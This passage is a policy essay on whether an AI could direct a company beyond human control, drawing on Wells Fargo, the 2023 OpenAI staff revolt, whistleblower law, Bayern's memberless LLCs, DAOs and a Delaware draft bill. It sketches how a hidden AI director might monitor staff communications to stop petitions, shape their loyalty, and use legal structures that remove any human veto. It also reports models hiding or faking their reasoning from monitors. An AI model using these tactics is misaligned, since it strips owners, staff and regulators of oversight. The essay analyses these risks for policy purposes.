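Secrecy is harder for an AI director in another way. Wells Fargo's leaders could admit every individual case and still deny a wider problem by blaming a few dishonest employees. An AI's control of a company is a single fact, which one employee with a copy of its instructions to the chief executive might be able to prove. But that employee would have to work close to the top, because a teller or a warehouse worker would never see such a document.

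### How long outsiders took

The bank's regulator, the OCC, also had early warnings. In January 2010 its examiners asked Tolstedt about some 700 whistleblower complaints. She replied that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, and that the bank investigated them. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that the examiners had asked for an analysis of the complaints or looked into their cause themselves.

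The examiners missed later opportunities too. In 2011 they dropped a planned review of how the bank handled whistleblowers because they had looked at the process the year before. In 2013 they examined the bank's compliance with consumer protection law but did not test any of the employees' allegations. They told the Treasury's inspector general that they had limited resources and competing priorities, and that they trusted the bank's explanations because of its solid reputation (Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020)).

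In autumn 2013 the bank fired about 35 employees after its first search for simulated funding, and the story became public when some of them talked to the *Los Angeles Times*. The paper's second article, that December, drew on interviews with 28 former and seven current employees in nine states. The city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city and county, and soon afterwards abolished its sales goals.

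That was 12 years after the internal report on gaming, more than six years after the examiners' meeting with Tolstedt and almost three after the first newspaper article. So the argument about patterns holds in the long run, but a hidden director could do a great deal with a company even in three years.

The personal consequences for senior executives were uneven. The board cancelled or took back more than $180 million of their pay, including about $66 million from Tolstedt. On appeal, the OCC reduced or dropped its penalties against three of the five people it had charged. In April 2025 the former chief auditor settled for $100,000 and a colleague for $50,000 (OCC 2025), compared with the $8.5 million the regulator had earlier ordered them to pay between them. In October 2025 a settlement replaced the $10 million penalty that the division's former risk officer had appealed, according to Orrick's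 *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that she paid nothing.

### Who exposes fraud, and how much stays hidden

Wells Fargo is a single case, and it is famous because the scheme eventually failed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and regulators outside the financial markets did so in 13% each.

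The paper attributes the employees' share partly to their coming across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while an outside investigator has to search for it. The paper's figure may be too low, because it credits a newspaper with some discoveries that could have started with a secret tip from an employee. Under its rules, Wells Fargo might well count as a media case, although the reporters depended on the bank's staff.

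But employees who expose a fraud usually suffer for it. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not do it again. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and an employee fired for other reasons may also blame retaliation. Still, colleagues deciding whether to speak up will hear these accounts and may be deterred.

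That sample leaves out frauds that nobody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated their number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001. After Enron's fraud came to light, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts closely. Investors and journalists examined them too.

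"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" compares Andersen's former clients with other companies by how often frauds that began before the scandal were later exposed. If the two groups had been equally likely to commit fraud, any difference must come from the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients. Suppose that 3% of those clients were found to have committed fraud, but only 1% of the other companies. Then at least two-thirds of the frauds at the other companies had gone undetected, and possibly more, because even the extra scrutiny could have missed some.

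"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a range of 24% to 45%, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These estimates hold only if Arthur Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supports. "Fraud" may also be too strong a word, since the companies settled the lawsuits and no court decided whether they had meant to deceive anyone.

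Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose about 6% of frauds at large companies, which is 17% of one third. The estimate is rough because the studies define and count fraud differently. Employees may also notice more frauds than they expose, since at Wells Fargo they noticed the fraud almost from the start.

Money appears to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million each. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect.

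Rewards like these could also persuade an employee to report an AI director that defrauded the government. But if the AI gave only lawful orders, an employee who discovered it would have no fraud to report, so they could not claim a reward and would still risk losing their job.

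## A staff revolt that overruled a board: OpenAI in November 2023

Wells Fargo's employees objected or left one at a time, so the bank could ignore or replace them. In November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, threatened to leave together, and within two days the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed. This is one of the clearest cases of employees defeating the people with legal authority over a company. Much of the evidence about how they did it emerged only in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether the board had been right.

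### A board that investors could not replace

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power. Microsoft invested $13 billion in three deals, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), but the nonprofit's board kept control. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation can usually vote out its directors, but OpenAI's investors had put their money into the subsidiary and had no vote over the nonprofit's board.

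By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without notice or a meeting. On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

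### From Friday to Wednesday

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and gave no examples. Brockman, whom the directors had also removed from the board, resigned from the company that day.

By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival developer, but the talks soon ended. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate his return, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati.

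On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless every director resigned and the board reinstated both men. Sutskever was among the signatories, who numbered 747 of 770 employees by that evening, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

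### What the witnesses added

Much of the case against Altman came from OpenAI's own executives, although in 2023 the affair looked like a clash between inexperienced outside directors and a united company. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. In his sworn testimony of October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had to wait until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

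Murati then became the first person to sign the staff's letter, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). One of the letter's complaints was that the board had replaced her. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had influenced the board's decision. Most of the 747 signatories therefore probably did not know that the first signatory was one of the board's main sources.

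The revolt also had leaders at the top, and Altman himself helped the staff organise it, though this does not mean their anger was insincere. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". In the early hours of Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the staff's letter. She replied that it would not matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

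Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He testified that he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

### Why the threat worked

OpenAI's board could not have replaced the company's staff within months, because the company's value lay largely in a few hundred people who knew how to build and run its models. Even finding a chief executive was difficult, and two candidates reportedly declined before Shear accepted. An AI directing a company of specialists would face the same problem. A staff revolt would threaten it much less if other AI agents could take over the work, and AI developers are already automating part of their own research.

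The employees could also see how many others had joined. Hundreds posted hearts on social media in support of Altman, and the undecided could then see from the growing list of signatures that signing was safe, since a company can hardly punish 700 people at once. Over half the staff had signed when the first reports appeared on Monday, and 97% had by the evening.

An AI director might prevent this kind of coordination if it ran the company's email and chat. It could notice a petition when only five people had signed, address each signer's worries separately and offer the organiser a promotion. Staff could organise on their own phones instead, much as OpenAI's employees used public social media, but they would still need a reason to act at the same time. OpenAI's employees had one because the board's announcement reached them all within minutes. A hidden AI director would announce nothing,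 so employees might become suspicious months apart, without knowing that others shared their suspicions.

Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for every OpenAI employee, according to their letter, quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Toner testified that the offer made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Divided among 770 people, that is about $38 million each, although Microsoft would be unlikely to pay everyone the same.

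Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he was worried about a mass departure, which would have been very bad for both companies. Whatever his motives, he had money and a stake in the outcome. Employees who rebelled against an AI director could also find a backer if a competitor wanted their skills. But the company's own investors would be unlikely to pay for a revolt against an AI that was making them rich. The competitor might also have an AI director, which would not help employees who objected to working under one.

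Many employees also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes that the dismissal coincided with a planned sale of employees' shares. The sale price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody can tell how many employees signed for the money and how many out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his shares that weekend. In May 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

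Employees who owned shares would have a reason to rebel against an AI that was ruining the company, but also to protect one whose decisions raised the share price.

The staff's threat to quit could work only on directors who wanted OpenAI to survive. When executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman, contrary to its mission, Toner answered that letting it collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and after he changed sides the remaining three gave in within two days. An AI director might be easier or harder to pressure than they were. If it needed the company's computers and income for its plans, it would have to bargain with the staff, but if it had already got what it wanted from the company, or could continue elsewhere, it could let them leave.

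A petition has far less force where these conditions are missing. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including directors and vice-presidents, asked the company not to let the US military use its Gemini models in classified operations (Fortune, 2026). They made up well under 1% of Google's workforce, so Google could lose all of them and still carry out the military contract.

### An AI in Altman's position

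OpenAI's board removed Altman partly because it no longer trusted what he told it about safety, and employees used their power to restore him. If a board found that an AI had been directing its company badly or dishonestly and voted to remove it, the staff might also want it back, and they could overrule the board even when it was trying to make the company safer.

An AI could earn its employees' support honestly. It might pay well, answer every message within seconds and never lose its temper. Felix Carson, a shop assistant who worked for Luna, thought the AI was a decent manager even though the shop was losing money. Staff at a profitable company would have better reasons to be loyal. An AI could also send every employee a personal account of the "coup" within a minute of the board's vote, whereas Altman and Brockman had to phone people one by one.

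The directors of OpenAI also had to prepare in secret. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Directors who wanted to remove an AI that managed their mail and calendars would have to meet in person and keep their notes on paper. But secrecy also hurt OpenAI's board, which had consulted so few people and published so little that employees heard its reasons mainly from its opponents.

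A near-unanimous petition doesn't prove that everyone agrees. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. A public list of names reassures people who want to sign, but it also exposes those who don't. By Monday evening only 23 names were missing, so the employees who hadn't signed would have been easy to identify.

The staff may still have been right. Sutskever conceded that the process had been rushed and that he had not checked several of Murati's claims with the people involved. He blamed the board's inexperience. The employees had reasonable grounds to oppose the directors, since they knew that their company was in danger and that the directors would not explain why. But they could not judge the evidence against Altman because almost none of them had seen it.

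The revolt also changed who oversaw the company. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others. Most of those he suggested were general business leaders, because he did not think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. OpenAI later closed two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, including hers, though the closures may have had causes other than the revolt.

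### What one employee may disclose

Employees who cannot start a revolt can still report what they know. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has protected some who do so at frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to silence these employees, or punish them for reporting a danger to their superiors, colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem, the state attorney general or federal authorities.

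The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model must also contribute to the incident in a particular way, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

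A safety researcher who finds that a model has been secretly choosing the company's projects may well be protected, because evading control is on the list, but only if the researcher has reason to think that deaths or damage on that scale could follow. If the model's choices are merely odd, or the directors have approved them, the law's protection for reports of catastrophic risk probably does not apply. An accountant who makes the same discovery is unlikely to be covered by these rules. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities, but letting an AI make a company's decisions is not in itself illegal.

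Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the employee must receive monthly updates on the investigation, and that officers and directors must see summaries every quarter. Wells Fargo's board lacked such an overview, so regular summaries could be an improvement. They would help less if the AI under suspicion wrote them, and the attorney general would then be the safer person to tell.

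The Wells Fargo scandal became public through a disclosure to a journalist, which the law does not protect. The law also mostly helps after the damage is done. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but the case may take years, as the retaliation complaints at Wells Fargo did.

Federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. The Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Existing federal protections for employees of listed companies concern fraud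 against shareholders, so they may not cover someone who reports a dangerous model.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports Grassley's argument that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from speaking out. In May 2024, for example, it emerged that departing OpenAI employees could lose their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Those shares had helped to unite the staff in 2023, and the risk of losing them gave employees a reason to keep quiet when they left.

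### Employees who are worried and still at work

By late 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies spoke to Mills for the report. In internal tests these models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

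Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would put profit before safety.

Two dozen sources cannot show how many of their colleagues agree, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But these employees understand the technology better than almost anyone, and they saw the models' behaviour themselves. Mills describes arguments inside the companies, not walkouts or refusals to work.

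The concern has had some effect. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that, to improve security, it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model. Anthropic's head of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

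Several things that united OpenAI's staff in 2023 are missing today. The employees then had one demand, which the board could meet with a single vote. Employees who are worried today disagree about the remedy, and an end to training would threaten the business that pays them. Their skills are still valuable, but the obvious place to take them is another leading developer, where they may find the same problem. No single event has made it clear to everyone at once that it is time to act. An employee may also reasonably think that resigning would only leave the work to colleagues who worry less.

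One proposal inside the companies is to stop releasing the most capable models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal-only use would also prevent customers and independent researchers from testing these models, so they would have to rely much more on employees to report what went wrong.

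## Companies designed to have no human members

OpenAI's directors were able to vote out their chief executive, though they then gave in to their staff, and Andon Market's founders could switch Luna off. American law may already allow a company in which nobody has that kind of power, as Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He described a limited liability company (LLC) that takes its decisions from software and has no members (the owners who would normally control it).

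### An agreement that follows a program

An LLC's members decide how to run it in an operating agreement, a private contract they do not have to file with the state. The agreement can use a formula to set each owner's share of the profits, and a court will enforce the result even if no human follows the calculation. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern mentions a colleague who was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. Possibly no human knew the amount, but the rise was still legally binding. Bayern reasons that if an agreement can give legal force to a program's output on one matter, it can do so on every matter.

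Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to create an LLC with no human members. A founder registers the LLC and becomes its only member. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that requires it to act as a program determines, and transfers the computers and any rights in the software to the company. Finally, the founder withdraws.

The software never becomes a member or manager, and could not, because it is not a legal person. Firms other than corporations may have companies as managers, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, but that does not extend to software. In Bayern's design, the LLC is the legal person, and the software's outputs count as the LLC's decisions.

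Bayern's example is a network of vending machines run by software, which pays people in Bitcoin to install and restock the machines and checks that the work was done. Once the company's founder has left, nobody inside it can close it, whereas Anthropic could have closed Claudius's shop at any time.

### Whether the company outlives its last member

The founder's withdrawal is the disputed step, because LLC laws ordinarily dissolve a company that has lost all its members, though not immediately. More than 20 states base their law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it, as in Bayern's hypothetical family LLC, where the last surviving parent dies and the children have 30 days to decide whether to join.

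The argument depends on whether an operating agreement may change the 90-day rule. The uniform act lists the rules that no agreement can override. The list includes a court's power to dissolve a company in certain cases but not the 90-day rule, which the drafters' comments describe as a default. On this reading, a founder can override the rule in the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, finds similar flexibility in New York, which allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Nevada's LLC statute has almost the same wording. Bayern says Virginia sets no default limit.

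Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, does not believe that courts would accept this. As Bayern recounts the objections, Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that a company without members stops being an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also notes that the statutes refer throughout to members and managers running the company, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her". Scherer's broader argument is that a company with no humans in control is an absurd result that no legislature intended.

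Bayern answers that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute plainly lets an LLC exist for a time without members. Companies have managed New York LLCs for decades despite the statute's pronouns. Several states also let people register "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until somebody needs the LLC.

Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, since a company that can go 180 days without members evidently doesn't cease to exist when the last one leaves. But it does not follow that a company can go without members forever. New York allows the extra time so that the last member's representative can agree to continue the company and bring in a new member, and Delaware has a similar rule. A judge could easily find that an agreement setting the period at 500 years defeats the rule's purpose, even if it fits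 the wording. Shelf companies are also weak support for Bayern's view, since they are held for a future owner. His case is strongest in states that closely follow the uniform act, where the 90-day period isn't tied to a search for a successor. Even there, LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) calls Bayern's reading "questionable".

Even if this argument failed and the LLC were dissolved, it would still exist while someone collected what it was owed, sold its assets and paid its creditors. This can take years, and Bayern suggests that a program could control even this stage. But the purpose of winding up is to close the business, so an AI would gain little besides time.

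### Owners without power

Bayern's second method avoids the dissolution rule. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, with identical agreements that hand control to a program. A and B then become members of each other, and the founder leaves both. Each company now has one member, so no statute about memberless companies applies. LoPucki, a law professor who finds the idea alarming, accepts that this method works.

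The same arrangement would fail in a corporation, which would still need human directors. Corporate statutes also generally stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, as *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out. LLC statutes usually have no such rule, but a hostile judge might still call the pair of LLCs a sham. For tax purposes, the United States by default treats an LLC with one owner as part of that owner. Each LLC would therefore be part of the other, and it is hard to say who would owe the tax. The companies could elect to be taxed as corporations, but a person would have to sign the election form.

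Bayern's next proposal keeps human members but makes them powerless. A founder recruits 1,000 strangers, pays each a small sum to join, and requires 990 votes to change the company's agreement or make a new business decision. The founder pays 20 of them extra to promise in advance to vote no, so at most 980 can vote yes and the program stays in control. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but judges rarely do. A New York appeal court has held that the test is whether the company can still pursue its purpose under its own agreement, and this company could.

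These designs may be unnecessary. One cooperative human could stay on as the only member and never intervene, or the founder could falsely name a member who does not exist. Bayern dislikes relying on a single passive member because that person could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money, which is a real weakness if the AI's control must be secure. But the arrangement is clearly lawful and doesn't depend on an untested reading of any statute, and the trade in nominee directors suggests that willing people can be hired cheaply. An AI-directed company is therefore much more likely to have one passive member than no members.

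### People the company would still need

Every version needs a human founder, or a company that humans founded, but only at the start. In a passage LoPucki quotes, Bayern compares legal personhood to fire: "it can be granted by anyone who already has it". An LLC under a program's control could register more LLCs for other programs.

Victims could also sue the founder. An LLC shields its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own negligence, so a founder who released a dangerous program could have to pay for the damage. This does little for victims if they cannot find the founder or the founder has no money.

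Public offices ask for people too. An LLC must keep a registered agent in its home state to receive legal papers, which commercial firms do for a modest annual fee. The federal tax authority is stricter, and since 2019 has issued tax numbers only to organisations that name a human "responsible party", someone who controls the organisation or its assets. Organisations must report any change of responsible party within 60 days. A founder who had left could not truthfully remain listed in that role. Banks also want the name of an individual in control, as in the loan to the Delaware company.

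In 2014 Bayern proposed Bitcoin as a way around banks, since it lets software hold and send money without an account in anyone's name. This works with suppliers and workers who accept Bitcoin, but it doesn't address taxes. LoPucki's more general solution is that a company run by an algorithm could hire people to open its bank accounts, meet its customers and appear in court. From outside, it might be "virtually indistinguishable" from any other company.

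Banks and tax offices ask for a person, so a company with no human members still needs humans to act for it, though none of them has to be able to overrule it. A hired manager who objects can resign but cannot dismiss the program, and might not know that they were working for one. A suspicious employee of an ordinary company can write to its owners, but this company would have no owner, or only another LLC controlled by the same software.

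Bayern doubts that anyone could successfully challenge such a company. If an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, they have suffered no legal wrong. Cancelling the sale would give the former owner, for no obvious reason, a house that has gained $40,000 in value.

That is persuasive about neighbours, but other people have better opportunities to question the LLC's status. Before the sale, the buyer's title insurer would commonly ask for the operating agreement to check who may sign. If the LLC sued a customer over an unpaid bill, the customer would have good reason to argue that the LLC had dissolved, although this might only delay payment, since a dissolved LLC can still collect its debts. A state can also bring its own proceedings.

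No company is publicly known to have completed Bayern's steps, and no court appears to have decided whether an LLC can last indefinitely without members. This is weak evidence that no such company exists, because operating agreements are private, the founder does not have to announce the withdrawal, and a company in a dispute could quickly admit a human member.

### Why one permissive state is enough

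LoPucki argues that a state would achieve little by changing its LLC law to prevent such companies, because a business can register in any state, wherever it operates. Other states let it do business there and leave its internal affairs to the law of the state where it registered. If one state allowed companies without human controllers, they could do business in all fifty.

States also earn money from registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A state that adds requirements risks losing customers to one that does not, and existing companies can move their registration. LoPucki concludes that this competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all". Reform would also face opposition from criminals who use anonymous companies, from privacy advocates, and from people who believe that competition between states produces good law. LoPucki expects algorithms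 to do best in crime, because courts cannot imprison them and they do not fear capture.

Events since 2018 have partly supported LoPucki, who thought Congress was unlikely to pass a bill requiring companies to tell the federal government who controls them. Congress passed one in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the requirement.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI systems. Alexander and Caviola (2026) observe in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that these laws do not address whether something that is not a person can run a company. In Bayern's design the LLC is the legal person and the software has no rights, so the bans would probably not apply to it. Newer bills elsewhere would also bar AI from holding corporate office, but an operating agreement can commit a company to following a program's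 output without giving the program any office. Utah and Tennessee also let organisations governed by blockchain software register as legal entities, which is roughly what LoPucki would predict.

The weak point in LoPucki's argument is Congress, which does not compete for registrations and could require every American company to have a human with the power to change its decisions. It has shown no sign of doing so, but a scandal involving an AI-run company might change that. In *Business Law Beyond Business*, Bayern suggests the milder step of tracking in public records the natural persons who act as a company's nominees, and says legislators should reconsider how accountable those people are. Victims could then identify a nominee, but that person might know nothing about the business.

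Whether a memberless LLC could own an AIC, the entity in Delaware's draft bill, depends on the bill's rules for owners.

### Blockchain organisations in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several American states had changed their company law to accommodate businesses operated entirely through computer code. The usual candidate for such a business is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose participants vote with the digital tokens they hold. Programs called smart contracts carry out the results on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

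Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that registers many foreign companies, have three such laws between them.

| Law | Role of the software | What the organisation still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC (2021) | The act as passed allowed management by algorithm | At least one member, a registered agent in Wyoming, and smart contracts that someone can update |
| Wyoming nonprofit association (2024) | Smart contracts can carry out its governance | At least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose |
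| Marshall Islands DAO LLC (2022) | The founders can choose management by algorithm | A local agent, and identity checks on the people who set it up and on large holders of voting rights |

None of these laws requires a board of human directors. Wyoming's are stricter than Bayern's scheme in one respect, because they require members. But a member can be another company, so two LLCs that owned each other might qualify. The rule about updating smart contracts rules out code that nobody can ever alter, but it doesn't require that a human hold the power to alter it. The 2021 act also dissolves a DAO that has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year, but this wouldn't affect a DAO that an AI kept active.

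The Marshall Islands ask more directly who is behind the organisation. This check works best at the start, when there are founders to identify. If voting rights are later spread among many small holders, or the holders always follow a program's recommendations, the authorities will know some names but not who makes the decisions.

In practice people have run these organisations. American CryptoFed, which in July 2021 became the first DAO to register in Wyoming, had a former mayor of Cheyenne as its chief executive. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a plan that comes closer to an AI-directed company. Students at the clinic considered making an AI the managing member of a Wyoming DAO LLC. The company would start by inventing things. Its human members would upload their values and objectives, and the AI would act on them once a majority had approved.

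The clinic's plan keeps a human veto, which Bayern's scheme removes. Unlike Bayern's scheme, it also requires the AI to count as a legal person in order to be a member. The clinic acknowledges that someone would first have to establish this, and it reported no company formed on this model.

The DAOs that courts have ruled on had not registered as companies. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a claim proceed against investors in Lido DAO on the theory that they were its partners and so liable for its debts. Rulings like this give human backers a strong reason to register a DAO under a law such as Wyoming's, which protects them from that liability.

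In another Californian case, the US regulator of futures markets sued Ooki DAO for running an unlicensed trading platform. The judge allowed the regulator to deliver the court papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. Bayern had foreseen that a company run by software would have to recognise that someone had sued it and hire a lawyer in time. For simple programs, Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to defend the company against lawsuits.

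## Draft laws for companies managed by AI in Delaware and Argentina

Bayern's company without members depends on an untested reading of LLC law. Two governments have proposed laws that would explicitly let an AI manage a new type of company. Delaware has a draft bill for the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has sent the Senate a bill for "non-human corporations". Neither was law by early December 2026. Both bills keep some humans, mostly to sign papers and answer for debts rather than to make the company's decisions.

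### How a Delaware AIC would work

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft law, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026), defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". This agent manages the company (an "AIC") and conducts its business. There is no board, so the rule that Delaware directors must be natural persons doesn't apply. The founding certificate must state that an AI manages the company, and the company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for.

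At first, AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state relaxes some rules for approved companies and supervises them. A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would choose the participants. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the programme would end after 30 months. The committee could also exempt an applicant from other Delaware laws and licensing rules if the responsible agency agreed. Some licensing rules require a qualified human, so an exemption could remove the need for human roles that are not mentioned in the draft.

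Under the draft, an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", defined as an entity, and an individual is not an entity. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell to a business but not to an individual shopper. It could sign a lease in its own name, which Luna could not do at Andon Market, but it could not serve Luna's customers. This may be a drafting error, since the draft also keeps consumer protection law in force. It is unclear whether an AIC could hire staff, because staff are individuals too.

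### The people who remain

Each AIC has one owner, called its member. The general definition allows the member to be a human or one of several kinds of Delaware entity. However, only entities can apply to the sandbox, and the successful applicant must become the member. During the trial, every AIC would therefore belong to another company, and the member's duties would affect humans only through that company.

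| Role | Must a human fill it? | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | No, only an AI agent can | Runs the business and documents every action |
| Member | No, and during the trial only a Delaware entity can | Supplies capital, owes loyalty and care, signs filings, and alone can sue in the AIC's name |
| Member representative | Yes | Acts for the member and receives legal papers |
| Contact for the sandbox committee | Yes | Deals with the state |
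| Registered agent | No, but it needs a human officer, director or managing agent at its office | Accepts legal papers and forwards them |

The member signs filings under penalty of perjury, but would rarely have to, because filings are only documents for the Secretary of State, such as the founding certificate or a change of name, and not contracts or invoices. The member can also have an agent sign, and the draft does not require the agent to be human. If an AI signed, the threat of a perjury charge would deter nobody. Anyone who lost money by relying on a false filing could recover damages only from those who knew it was false.

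The draft gives the member representative no duty to supervise the AI, though the role looks more like that of a human in charge. It also sets no limit on how many AICs one person may represent, so the Sark resident with more than 1,300 directorships could have taken the job. The human at the registered agent's office only has to pass on papers and would have little reason to know anything about the business.

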